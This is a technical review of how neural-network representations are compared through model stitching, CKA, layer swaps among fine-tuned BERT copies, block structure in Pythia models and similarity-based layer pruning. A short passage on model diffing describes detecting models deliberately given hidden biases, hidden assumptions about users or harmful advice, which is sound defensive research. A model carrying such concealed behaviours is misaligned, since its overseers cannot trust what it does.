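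Brown and colleagues also trained their connecting layers on the task loss. But these failures mostly make different representations appear similar, whereas the SoLU result is about a penalty that remained after training. Balogh and Jelasity accept such penalties as evidence that representations differ in function. The comparison between the two directions is less secure, because SoLU late layers might be easier to hack than GeLU ones. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network as a control, to see how much the connecting layer learns by itself. Doing this for both sets of late layers would help to show whether one direction works better because its early layers provide better representations or because its late layers are easier to hack.

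### Matching the vectors directly

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which trains the connecting layer φ without using the task. It minimises the distance between φ(F(x)) and the vector that the receiver's own early layers produce for x. If φ is affine, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. In their tests, every layer was most similar to itself under direct matching, and the successful stitches used vectors that resembled the receiver's normal ones.

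Direct matching would be a good way to repeat the SoLU experiment. It would not reward the connecting layer for producing unnatural vectors, and because it has an exact solution, it would avoid the training difficulties that complicate the original controls. But it can be too strict, because it counts every difference between vectors, even those that the receiver's later layers ignore.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used direct matching to join language models of different sizes within the same family. They trained affine maps in both directions at once, with an extra term to make each map closer to the inverse of the other. They measured the loss on ordinary web text. The percentages show the increase over the receiver's own loss.

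| Smaller and larger model | Own losses | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 and 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 and 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 and 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

In all three pairs, using the smaller model as the sender raised the receiver's loss by a larger percentage. Chen and colleagues concluded that the weaker model limits the result. The SoLU result fits this pattern if SoLU models have less capacity, so the pattern gives Brown and colleagues' guess some indirect support.

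The table also shows why each direction needs its own baseline. For the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, the raw loss is higher when the larger model is the sender, which suggests the opposite conclusion from the percentages. Separate baselines matter less for SoLU and GeLU models if they predict text about equally well on their own.

### Checking what the sender ignores

Direct matching can still rate two models as similar when they rely on different features. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one image classifier on ordinary pictures and another on pictures with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class. The second classifier relied on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. Ordinary stitching still rated the two as highly similar in their deep layers, whether the connecting layer learned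 from the receiver's outputs or by direct matching.

Their remedy checks whether both models ignore the same differences between inputs. For each training picture, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's early layers give it almost the same vector as the original picture. They train the connecting layer on these altered pictures, using the receiver's response to them as the target, and then test the stitched model on normal pictures. If the receiver also responds to each altered picture as it does to the original, the connecting layer learns a mapping that works on normal pictures. If the receiver depends on something the sender ignores, the targets are wrong and the stitch fails. Similarity between the ordinary classifier and the pixel-based one fell to chance under this test.

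This method is less relevant to the SoLU result because it mainly detects when models only appear similar, and Brown and colleagues reported a difference. It would also need changes to work on text, because tokens can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can.

### Requiring good stitches in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved what a perfect stitch implies. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations and Y the answer to a task. They call the representations functionally similar when

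I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

The first term is the information that Z₂ adds about Y once Z₁ is known, and the second is the reverse. Both are zero when the representations contain the same information about the task.

They prove that this holds if and only if perfect stitches exist in both directions, meaning that each stitch has the same loss as the receiver on its own. The proof assumes that each receiver makes the best possible use of its representation and that the connecting layer can be any function. If Z₁ contains everything that Z₂ reveals about Y, some connecting layer can extract it. Conversely, a connecting layer can't create information missing from Z₁, so a perfect stitch from Z₁ to Z₂ means that Z₁ has all the information that Z₂ has about Y. One perfect stitch therefore shows only that the sender's information about Y includes the receiver's. For example, a layer's input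 can always be stitched into its output, because the layer itself is a perfect connection, but the reverse may fail if the layer discards information.

In practice, connecting layers are limited, usually to affine maps. Almudévar and Ortega extend the result to this case by counting only the information that the permitted maps and the receiver can use. In each direction, they divide the stitched model's accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy, and they use the lower ratio as the similarity score. They tested image models, but no transformers. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers, results in the two directions often differed substantially.

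Brown and colleagues had already stitched in both directions, so this framework applies to their result. Their result counts against their suggestion that GeLU representations may contain strictly more useful information. If they did, and a linear map could extract it, GeLU early layers should feed SoLU late layers without a penalty, but that stitch had a higher loss than either self-stitch. The results fit better with the idea that each representation lacks something the other model's late layers can use, and that SoLU perhaps lacks more. The lower-ratio score would not show this asymmetry, so a study of direction needs to report both ratios.

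### Joining large language models

Several studies in 2026 joined models hundreds of times larger than Brown and colleagues'. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used an affine map to pass one model's final vectors into another model's output head, which converts vectors into token scores. They tested 34 pairs of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some pairs wrote coherent text, especially when their tokenizers split text in similar ways. Every pair whose first model had fewer than 4 billion parameters did worse.

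These stitches also worked better from stronger to weaker models. On their own, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70 percent on 100 multiple-choice exam questions and Llama3-8B scored 58 percent. Qwen's vectors scored 68 percent through Llama's output head, while Llama's vectors scored 48 percent through Qwen's output head. This only weakly supports the capacity explanation of the SoLU result, because the sender does nearly all the computation when the receiver contributes only an output head.

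When Gorbett and Jana joined the same two models a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up, accuracy fell to zero. They concluded that the compatibility lies in how models arrange their outputs and isn't evidence of shared reasoning. But Chen and colleagues successfully joined models at intermediate layers, though their pairs had the advantage of coming from the same family and being trained on the same data.

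*Represented but misread* (2026) joined even more closely related models, a base model and a version of it fine-tuned on example answers. Every combination wrote fluent text, but on a test of authorship judgments it still mattered which model supplied the early layers. A stitched model with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base version of Apertus and the rest from the fine-tuned version did at least as well as the base model. The reverse combination lost the base model's ability to make these judgments, so a stitched model can have a good average loss and still lack a particular ability.

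Other researchers join models to save computation. *BridgeKV* (2026) converts the vectors that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stores while reading a text, so that a 1-billion-parameter model can write the answer. On questions about stories, a linear connecting layer scored 64.4 for overlap with reference answers, and the best design, which added a nonlinear correction, scored 67.0. The linear layer therefore came close to the best result, though both models come from the same series.

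In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined a transformer to RWKV, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, and one trained adapter could connect them at several depths. The stitched models answered multiple-choice questions, and those the researchers tested on writing produced grammatical text. One combination, with 5 transformer layers followed by 27 RWKV layers, needed 84.4 percent less memory for stored attention vectors than the original transformer and was about as accurate as RWKV alone. However, RWKV alone needs no such memory, and no combination was as accurate as the original transformer. Predictions also became much worse on Wikipedia articles, which were outside the adapter's training data. The researchers had chosen an easy case, in which both models had the same tokenizer, number of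 layers and width.

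## Where fine-tuned models that score alike begin to differ

Stitching usually needs a trained connecting layer because separately trained models arrange their vectors differently. Models that start from the same pretrained weights can sometimes be stitched without one. Brown and colleagues used this to study models that score almost the same on an ordinary test but behave very differently on a harder one.

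### Equal scores, different mistakes

The models come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, for which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, meaning that they trained the pretrained model further on a particular task. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, taken from a dataset called MNLI. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

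On MNLI pairs held back from training, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The copies also tended to fail on the same pairs. Any two gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average, and all 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. That assumption fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent on pairs where this shortcut fails. Among these, on pairs that only swap subject and object, as in the example, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent.

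The copies weren't guessing, although even the best look poor against the 50 percent that random guessing would score on HANS, which has only two answers. When the hypothesis reused the premise's words and did follow from it, every copy answered correctly at least 93 percent of the time. The best copies could therefore partly distinguish valid pairs from invalid ones, while the worst accepted nearly all pairs of either kind.

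### Separate regions of the loss landscape

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a matching difference in the models' weights. One can picture a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss landscape gives each point a height, which is the loss of a model with those weights. The points on a straight line between models A and B are blends of the two:

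θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss of these blends on 512 ordinary examples, increasing α in steps of 0.1. If the loss doesn't rise along the line, the two models lie in the same basin; otherwise, a barrier separates them.

The usual barrier height compares each blend's loss with a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, so it can miss a bump in the middle of the line. Suppose the loss starts at 0.45, falls to 0.40, rises to 0.44, falls to 0.40 again and ends at 0.45. No blend is worse than the two original models, so the barrier height is zero, but the loss still rises by 0.04 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier on any segment of the line, which they called the convexity gap.

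They grouped the 100 MNLI models by this gap, without using HANS, and found a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. The larger cluster averaged 30.1 percent on the pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the smaller one averaged 9.6 percent. No model in the smaller cluster scored above about 16 percent.

Models in the larger cluster tended to assume, wrongly, that a premise implies any complete clause inside it. For example, they took "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to imply "The artist slept". A model has to recognise clauses to make this mistake consistently. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the larger cluster had learned some syntax, while the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. Researchers call models in the larger cluster "generalizing" and those in the smaller one "heuristic", although both use shortcuts.

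Juneja and colleagues also followed models through training on a different task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved to the larger one, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. More training therefore wouldn't necessarily fix a model that had adopted the wrong strategy.

### Swapping layers directly

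Blending changes every layer at once, so a barrier doesn't show which layers differ. To find out, Brown and colleagues took the 10 best and 10 worst of the 100 models on the word-overlap part of HANS. They fed the early layers of one model into the late layers of another, with no connecting layer, and measured accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples. The 20 models gave 190 pairings, with 45 among the best, 45 among the worst and 100 between the groups.

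A direct swap can work here because fine-tuned copies of one model inherit the same axes and seem to keep them. Juneja and colleagues checked this by looking for the order of neurons within each attention head that best matched one fine-tuned model to another. The search returned the original order.

Direct swapping also rules out the kind of hacking that Balogh and Jelasity found, since there is no connecting layer to train.

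When the first model supplied up to about 75 percent of the layers, swapping barely reduced accuracy in any pairing. When it supplied at least ten of this BERT's 12 layers, accuracy dropped significantly in the mixed pairings but hardly at all within either group. The pairings within each group serve as a control, showing that fine-tuning doesn't make the late layers of every copy incompatible.

Brown and colleagues concluded that all the models build similar, generally useful features in their early layers, and that only the final layers determine each model's strategy. The swaps on MNLI support the narrower claim that any earlier differences are too small to affect answers to ordinary questions. A small difference at layer 5 might still lead later layers towards one strategy, and MNLI accuracy might not reveal it because both strategies usually give the same answer there. HANS is a better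 test because the strategies give different answers on it. When Brown and colleagues ran the swapped models on HANS, they again reported distinct differences between the groups at the final stitching layer, which fits a late split.

### An apparent contradiction in the CKA result

Brown and colleagues also computed CKA between the models at each layer, using MNLI pairs. In early layers, the scores didn't depend on which group the models came from. The main text reports that in late layers, at about the depth where the swaps began to fail, CKA between the groups "significantly exceeds" CKA within them. Higher CKA means greater similarity, so the best models would have resembled the worst ones more than they resembled each other, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

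The appendix contradicts that sentence. It describes the same plot as evidence that the groups' features diverge in late layers. It also combines the CKA scores of all the layers into one distance between two models:

d = √(Σᵢ arccos(CKAᵢ)²)

A layer with a CKA of 1 adds nothing to this distance, and layers with lower scores add more. For example, if nine layers have a CKA of 1 and the last three have a CKA of 0.9, the distance is about 0.78. Brown and colleagues report that the best and worst models form two distinct clusters by this measure. Distances must therefore be larger between the groups than within them, which means CKA must be lower between the groups. The plot's caption labels the values as CKA, so the sentence in the main text probably reverses the direction, perhaps because it describes dissimilarity instead of similarity.

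Even read this way, the CKA result is weaker evidence than the swaps. Brown and colleagues padded every input to 512 tokens and compared the vectors at all 512 positions. Most MNLI pairs are far shorter, so most of the rows probably describe padding, whereas BERT's classifier uses only the final vector at the first position. Brown and colleagues also recorded each block's output before it was added to the residual stream, so the vectors leave out much of what the next layer receives. In the abstract on their laboratory's website, they credit only stitching with locating the split.

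### How much the comparison establishes

The swaps used only the ten best and ten worst models, which makes the contrast as sharp as possible. The other 80 lie between them, and Juneja and colleagues found that behaviour changes gradually near the boundary between clusters. The swaps therefore don't show whether two models with moderately different HANS scores would also split at a particular layer.

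The 190 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they involve only 20 models. Each model appears in 19 pairings, so one unusual model can affect a tenth of the data. Brown and colleagues based their confidence intervals on all the pairings. If they treated the pairings as independent, the intervals would be too narrow. A fairer check would shuffle the labels "best" and "worst" among the 20 models many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a gap at least as large as the real one.

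A more important limitation is that Brown and colleagues already knew which group each model belonged to. They hope the scores will spare developers from needing special test sets, but for that the scores would have to sort unlabelled models correctly. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't attempt this, whereas Juneja and colleagues did this with the convexity gap. Success on this one set of models also doesn't show that the scores work on others. In a test on other BERT models, *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.08 to 0.23 between CKA and accuracy on unfamiliar data.

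Simpler measures also pick up some of the difference. The two clusters averaged 84.4 and 83.9 percent on MNLI, a gap of 2.5 times the spread within the larger cluster. A developer would probably dismiss half a percentage point as noise, and often rightly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the same size of BERT on a smaller paraphrase dataset. The runs that scored in the top 15 percent on the validation set were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set. But Juneja and colleagues also found that the plain distance between two models' weights, which requires no test data, separated the MNLI clusters very clearly. The swaps are mainly useful for showing where the models diverge. Measuring weight distance one layer at a time would be a useful comparison, because it might show the same thing with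 less computation.

It is also unclear how common such splits are. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, did better on HANS and showed no clear clusters. The clusters in BERT also mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier by itself before fine-tuning the whole model.

Fine-tuned models may diverge in the later layers partly because fine-tuning changes those layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the largest changes to representations in the later layers of OLMo2, a family of newer language models. Any two strategies learned during fine-tuning might then diverge there, whatever they involved. But the pattern depends on the task. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for other languages changed the weights most in the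 bottom and top layers, while safety training changed the middle layers more.

### Finding hidden differences in newer models

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) goes beyond comparison by changing a model's representation and measuring the effect. It uses two small Pythia models, each pretrained with ten different random seeds, whereas the BERT copies shared their pretrained weights. After fine-tuning, accuracy on unfamiliar questions that required combining two separately learned facts ranged from 21 to 32 percent across the 160-million-parameter versions and from 30 to 54 percent across the 410-million-parameter ones.

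The researchers then fine-tuned the worst of the smaller versions again while pushing its layer-10 representation towards that of a strong version. Its accuracy rose from 22.2 to 40.3 percent. In a control that kept layer 10 close to the model's own earlier representation, accuracy reached only 25.6 percent. This result is stronger evidence than a similarity score would be that the representation affects how well the model generalises. The choice of layer mattered, as it did for BERT. At layer 2, copying the strong version raised accuracy little more than the control did.

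Much of the recent work on hidden differences is called model diffing, which studies how a model's representations and internal mechanisms change during fine-tuning. Its methods are usually meant to describe what changed, whereas CKA and stitching only measure how much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), for example, compares activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject and finds that the differences reveal what the model was trained on.

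Many of these methods use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers can look for features that become stronger or weaker after fine-tuning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a given feature, since the fine-tuning texts may bring out features the original model already had. One remedy is to update the autoencoder in stages, changing the model and the texts separately, to see which change produced the feature.

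A crosscoder extends this approach by learning one list of features for two models together, which helps identify features that only one of them has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to models with different architectures and recommends it as a first step towards finding unexpected behaviour, with other methods used to validate the findings.

Comparing outputs can also work. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose scores fine-tuning changed most. On models that researchers had deliberately given hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

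All these methods depend on the texts that researchers choose. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two diffing methods on models with known changes. Both identified a model that gave harmful advice after fine-tuning, but they missed another model's hidden assumption about the user's gender because it rarely affected the responses to the 1,000 prompts. They instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as repetitive text. Choosing texts was easier for the BERT models, since ordinary MNLI pairs revealed a difference between the groups.

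## Blocks of similar layers in the Pythia models

The BERT comparisons matched each layer only with the layer at the same depth in another model. Scoring every layer against every other layer gives a similarity matrix, which shows where in a model the representation changes most. Brown and colleagues computed such matrices for the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the same text in sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They found blocks of layers with similar representations. In image models, a small share of the inputs can produce such blocks, and the extreme activations in language models might do the same.

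### Reading a layer-by-layer similarity matrix

Each row and each column stands for a layer, and each cell holds the score for that pair. These invented CKA scores describe a model with five layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
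| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The diagonal is always 1, because it compares each layer with itself. Here, layers 2 to 4 form a square of high scores with sharp edges, which researchers call a block. If every layer changed the representation by about the same amount, the scores would instead fall evenly with distance from the diagonal. Neighbouring layers tend to score high anyway, because each adds its output to the same residual stream, so the edges of a block are more informative than the high scores inside it.

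A matrix can also compare two models, with one model's layers as the rows and the other's as the columns. The diagonal entries then no longer compare a layer with itself, and the matrix is rectangular if the models differ in depth. A patch of high scores means a run of layers in one model resembles a run of layers in the other.

### Three groups of layers and one odd model

In the largest model Brown and colleagues compared, which has 6.9 billion parameters, similarity fell gradually as layers got further apart (the paper's text states the reverse, evidently by mistake). The model's 32 layers also formed three groups: the first three layers, the last layer and the 28 in between. Similarity scores were higher within groups than between them.

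The earliest layers of the 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B models closely resembled those of the 6.9B model. The paper's introduction extends this finding to models as small as 70 million parameters, but the paper's plots compare each model below 1 billion parameters only with itself.

Brown and colleagues suggest that early layers are similar because they all do detokenization, which means joining word fragments and split phrases into more useful units. Elhage and colleagues had found early neurons that respond to compounds such as "birthday party". The detokenization explanation is plausible but untested. Another possibility is that a token's vector near the input still depends mostly on which token it is. Repeated tokens would then have similar vectors within each model, and this shared pattern would make the early layers of any two models look similar. Comparing the models' initial token vectors, before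 the first layer, would help to separate the two explanations, because no joining has happened yet.

The middle layers of the 1B and 1.4B models also resembled those of the 6.9B model, but the middle layers of the 2.8B model did not resemble those of any of the other three. The 2.8B model's early block had only two layers, while the others had three, so Brown and colleagues suggest that its representations diverge very early. This difference did not show up in the Pythia models' benchmark results, which improve steadily with size.

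One possible reason is the architecture. An attention block has several heads, and each head compares tokens using vectors of a fixed length, the head dimension. Pythia uses a quarter of each vector's coordinates to encode the tokens' positions.

| Pythia model | Head dimension | Coordinates for position | Layers in early block | Middle layers resemble the other large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
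| 70M, 160M, 410M | 64 | 16 | – | – |
| 1B | 256 | 64 | 3 | Yes |
| 1.4B | 128 | 32 | 3 | Yes |
| 2.8B | 80 | 20 | 2 | No |
| 6.9B | 128 | 32 | 3 | Yes |
| 12B | 128 | 32 | – | – |

Brown and colleagues hypothesize that the 2.8B model's odd result may be due to its head dimension, which is much smaller than that of its neighbours. The evidence is only a correlation based on one unusual model. The 1B model also has an unusual head dimension, twice that of the larger models, yet its middle layers look like theirs. Testing the hypothesis would require training a 2.8B model with a head dimension of 128 and everything else unchanged. It would also require training the original design again from a different random start, since the odd result might be specific to one training run.

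Brown and colleagues also found that layers within a model became more alike as model size increased to 1 billion parameters. They note that this doesn't isolate the effect of size, because larger Pythia models are usually both wider and deeper, and they also predict text better.

### Dominant inputs in image models

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) first described block structure. The researchers trained convolutional networks of many widths and depths to classify small photographs, and blocks of similar layers appeared as the networks became wider or deeper. Blocks also appeared in narrower networks when the researchers reduced the training data, so the blocks depended on a network's size relative to its data.

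Within a block, a single principal direction held most of each layer's variance. As that share approaches 1, linear CKA reduces to

CKA(X, Y) ≈ ⟨u_X, u_Y⟩²

where u_X lists every input's position along the first principal direction of X, scaled to length 1, and u_Y does the same for Y. A high score then means only that two layers arrange the inputs similarly along one direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that this arrangement persisted from layer to layer through the block. When they removed the first principal direction from the representations, the block almost disappeared.

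Networks with different random starts all had blocks, but the block in one network didn't resemble the block in another. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked at which images lay furthest along the dominant direction. A few images had values along it that were orders of magnitude larger than the median, and the same images stood out in different layers of the block. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different random start.

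The researchers then left the dominant images out of the comparison, without changing the networks. Removing the top 10 percent eliminated the block in all three networks they examined, and removing the top 1 percent was enough in one. Synthetic images supported the same explanation. In the network that responded to blue, a plain blue image produced even larger activations than the photographs, while a plain white image produced much smaller ones. The other network showed the opposite pattern.

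Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks. Penalising any layer whose first principal direction accounted for more than 20 percent of the variance eliminated them without reducing accuracy.

To see how a single input can have this effect, suppose that two layers each represent four tokens with two coordinates. In both layers, the first coordinate is 40 for the first token and 0 for the others. The second coordinate is (0, 1, −1, 0) in one layer and (0, 1, 1, −2) in the other. Linear CKA between the layers is above 0.9999. Without the first token, it is exactly 0, because the second coordinates of the other three tokens are uncorrelated between the layers.

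Nguyen and colleagues left open whether language models behave the same way. They studied large networks trained on small datasets, whereas language models learn from far more data.

### Extreme activations in language models

Language models have extreme values in their representations that can dominate a similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the later layers, one to five coordinates dominated. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 contributed about 99 percent of the average similarity. After the researchers removed the largest coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the old ones.

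Timkey and van Schijndel tested each coordinate's effect on the models' predictions by setting it to zero. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions. The values of those coordinates were closely related to a token's position and to punctuation. The researchers recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. CKA subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so such coordinates can still dominate it.

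A coordinate can be extreme for most tokens or for only a few. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies coordinates that are extreme for most tokens in the last layer of models including Pythia-12B, and finds that they help a model predict frequent words. Massive activations, by contrast, occur only on particular tokens, usually the first in the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documents them in many model families, including LLaMA, Mistral, Phi and Falcon. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's vector grows abruptly at one early layer and then points in almost the same direction in the layers that follow, regardless of the text.

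Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one such token is enough to make a representation nearly one-dimensional. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The leading direction of the matrix then holds at least

M / (M + R)

of its total squared size. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, if the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this share is at least 99.9 percent. If it is 100 times as long, the share is at least 91 percent, but if it is only 10 times as long, the guarantee falls to 9 percent. In the models they studied, the first token's vector typically became extreme within the first few layers. Near the output, the other tokens' vectors grew until the difference was less than tenfold.

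Their matrices were not centred, but CKA uses centred matrices. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that, at a middle layer, the first principal direction held 96.4 percent of the centred variance in Pythia-1.4B and 95.7 percent in Pythia-6.9B. It held much less at the last layer of the 1.4B model. If two layers have shares this high and agree on the first direction, all their other directions together can add only about 0.002 to an ordinary linear CKA score.

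### Whether extreme tokens explain the Pythia blocks

The location of these activations fits the blocks well. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median at every layer of nine Pythia models. The ratio was much smaller in the first one to three layers and the last one or two than in the middle. This pattern was clearer in larger models, except for the 2.8B model, whose measurements were noisier. Brown and colleagues found similar boundaries between blocks and also found the 2.8B model to be unusual, but neither paper connects the activations to the blocks.

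If the same tokens dominate the middle layers of the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, those layers could look alike even if the models represent ordinary tokens differently. If other tokens dominate in the 2.8B model, its middle layers would look different from theirs, much as the image network that responded to blue differed from the one that responded to white. But noisy measurements alone don't show that this happened.

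Blocks like these are common in newer models. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports them in thirteen models from six families. In *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025), the first two layers and the last differ from the middle layers in three LLaMA-based models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model's matrix changes little across datasets. A first-token effect would explain this, because every text has a first token, but so would a consistent way of processing ordinary tokens.

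*CAST* (2025) interprets three blocks as phases with "fundamentally different computational operations". The scores can't establish that difference if a few tokens produce them. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also divide processing into three phases, using the extreme first token to mark the boundaries. While that token is extreme, many attention heads focus on it, so they bring little information into the other tokens' vectors. The edge of a block might therefore mark a real change in processing, even if the high scores inside the block reveal little about most tokens.

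Brown and colleagues' method also gives reason to doubt that first tokens alone produced the Pythia blocks. They used a corrected version of CKA that leaves out each token's product with itself, and each of their matrices covered one sequence, with only one first token. In the four-token example, this correction would completely remove the extreme token's influence. In a real model, the first token could still affect the score through its products with other tokens. A second extreme token would restore most of the effect, because the product of two extreme vectors is very large. The sequences could easily have contained one, since massive activations also occur on delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.

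The image studies used the same correction, but their blocks still appeared after it, probably because each batch of 256 images contained several dominant images. Delisle and Tan pooled many sequences, so their matrices contained many first tokens. Their percentages therefore don't apply directly to Brown and colleagues' matrices.

Recomputing the Pythia matrices without the extreme tokens, as Nguyen and colleagues did with images, would test whether those tokens cause the blocks. If the blocks remained, the layers would also represent ordinary tokens similarly. Dropping only the first position might not be enough. Delisle and Tan found that this cut the first principal direction's share of variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. It would be safer to drop every token with an unusually long vector, and to repeat the comparison separately with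 the first principal direction removed. For the 2.8B model, listing the tokens with the longest vectors would show whether they differ from those in the other models.

### Comparing eleven sites inside each layer

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, recorded activations at 11 sites in every layer, such as the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They computed linear CKA between every pair of sites, of which a 32-layer model has 352. Unlike a matrix with one row per layer, the resulting matrix can show what happens within a layer.

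The researchers kept the highest tenth of the scores in each row of the resulting matrix, then used a method from brain research to place every site on one axis, so that sites with similar patterns of scores lay close together. They didn't look for blocks in the matrix. They did this analysis for six base models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and for versions of those models trained further in reasoning. They compared the positions to find which layers had shifted most, and in each pair they selected a run of neighbouring layers that made up 15 to 35 percent of the model.

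To test whether these layers mattered, Lee and colleagues copied the layers' weights from the reasoning model into a version trained to follow instructions, with no further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems they had used to select the layers, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. In all 18 combinations of model and test, these layers worked better than the average of equally long runs of layers elsewhere. They also beat runs selected directly from changes in the CKA scores, so the extra selection steps were useful.

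This evidence is stronger than the Pythia matrices because the researchers changed the models and measured the effect. Extreme tokens are also less of a concern, because in the six main pairs the sites lie inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, after a normalisation step that gives the tokens' vectors similar lengths. Sites further along could still have extreme values, since feed-forward blocks produce the massive activations.

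But the choice of texts affected the result. When Lee and colleagues used the competition problems to select a run of layers, that run beat the average of three random alternatives in three of the six models for one set of problems, and in only one of the six for the other.

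## Whether similar neighbouring layers are redundant

In most language models, neighbouring layers score as highly similar. They share a residual stream, so they could look alike whatever the later one does. Researchers have nonetheless often concluded from this similarity that the later layer does little, and that pruning (removing) it would make the model smaller and faster with little loss of performance.

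### Pruning by similarity

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that deleting a layer should do little damage if that layer changes the residual stream only slightly. Deletion should normally do damage because the next layer receives an input it wasn't trained on, but in this case the input is almost the same as before.

They measured the change with the angular distance between the stream x at one layer and the stream y some layers later:

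d(x, y) = arccos(x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)) / π

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues measured it only at the last token of each text and averaged it over many texts. To remove n layers, they found the run of n layers with the smallest distance between its input and its output, deleted it and connected the layers on either side. They then usually "healed" the model with a short round of fine-tuning on web text.

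They tested models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions. After healing, accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to chance once they had removed about 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral-7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models.

In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), but MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the shallow layers probably store knowledge, while the deeper ones matter more for reasoning.

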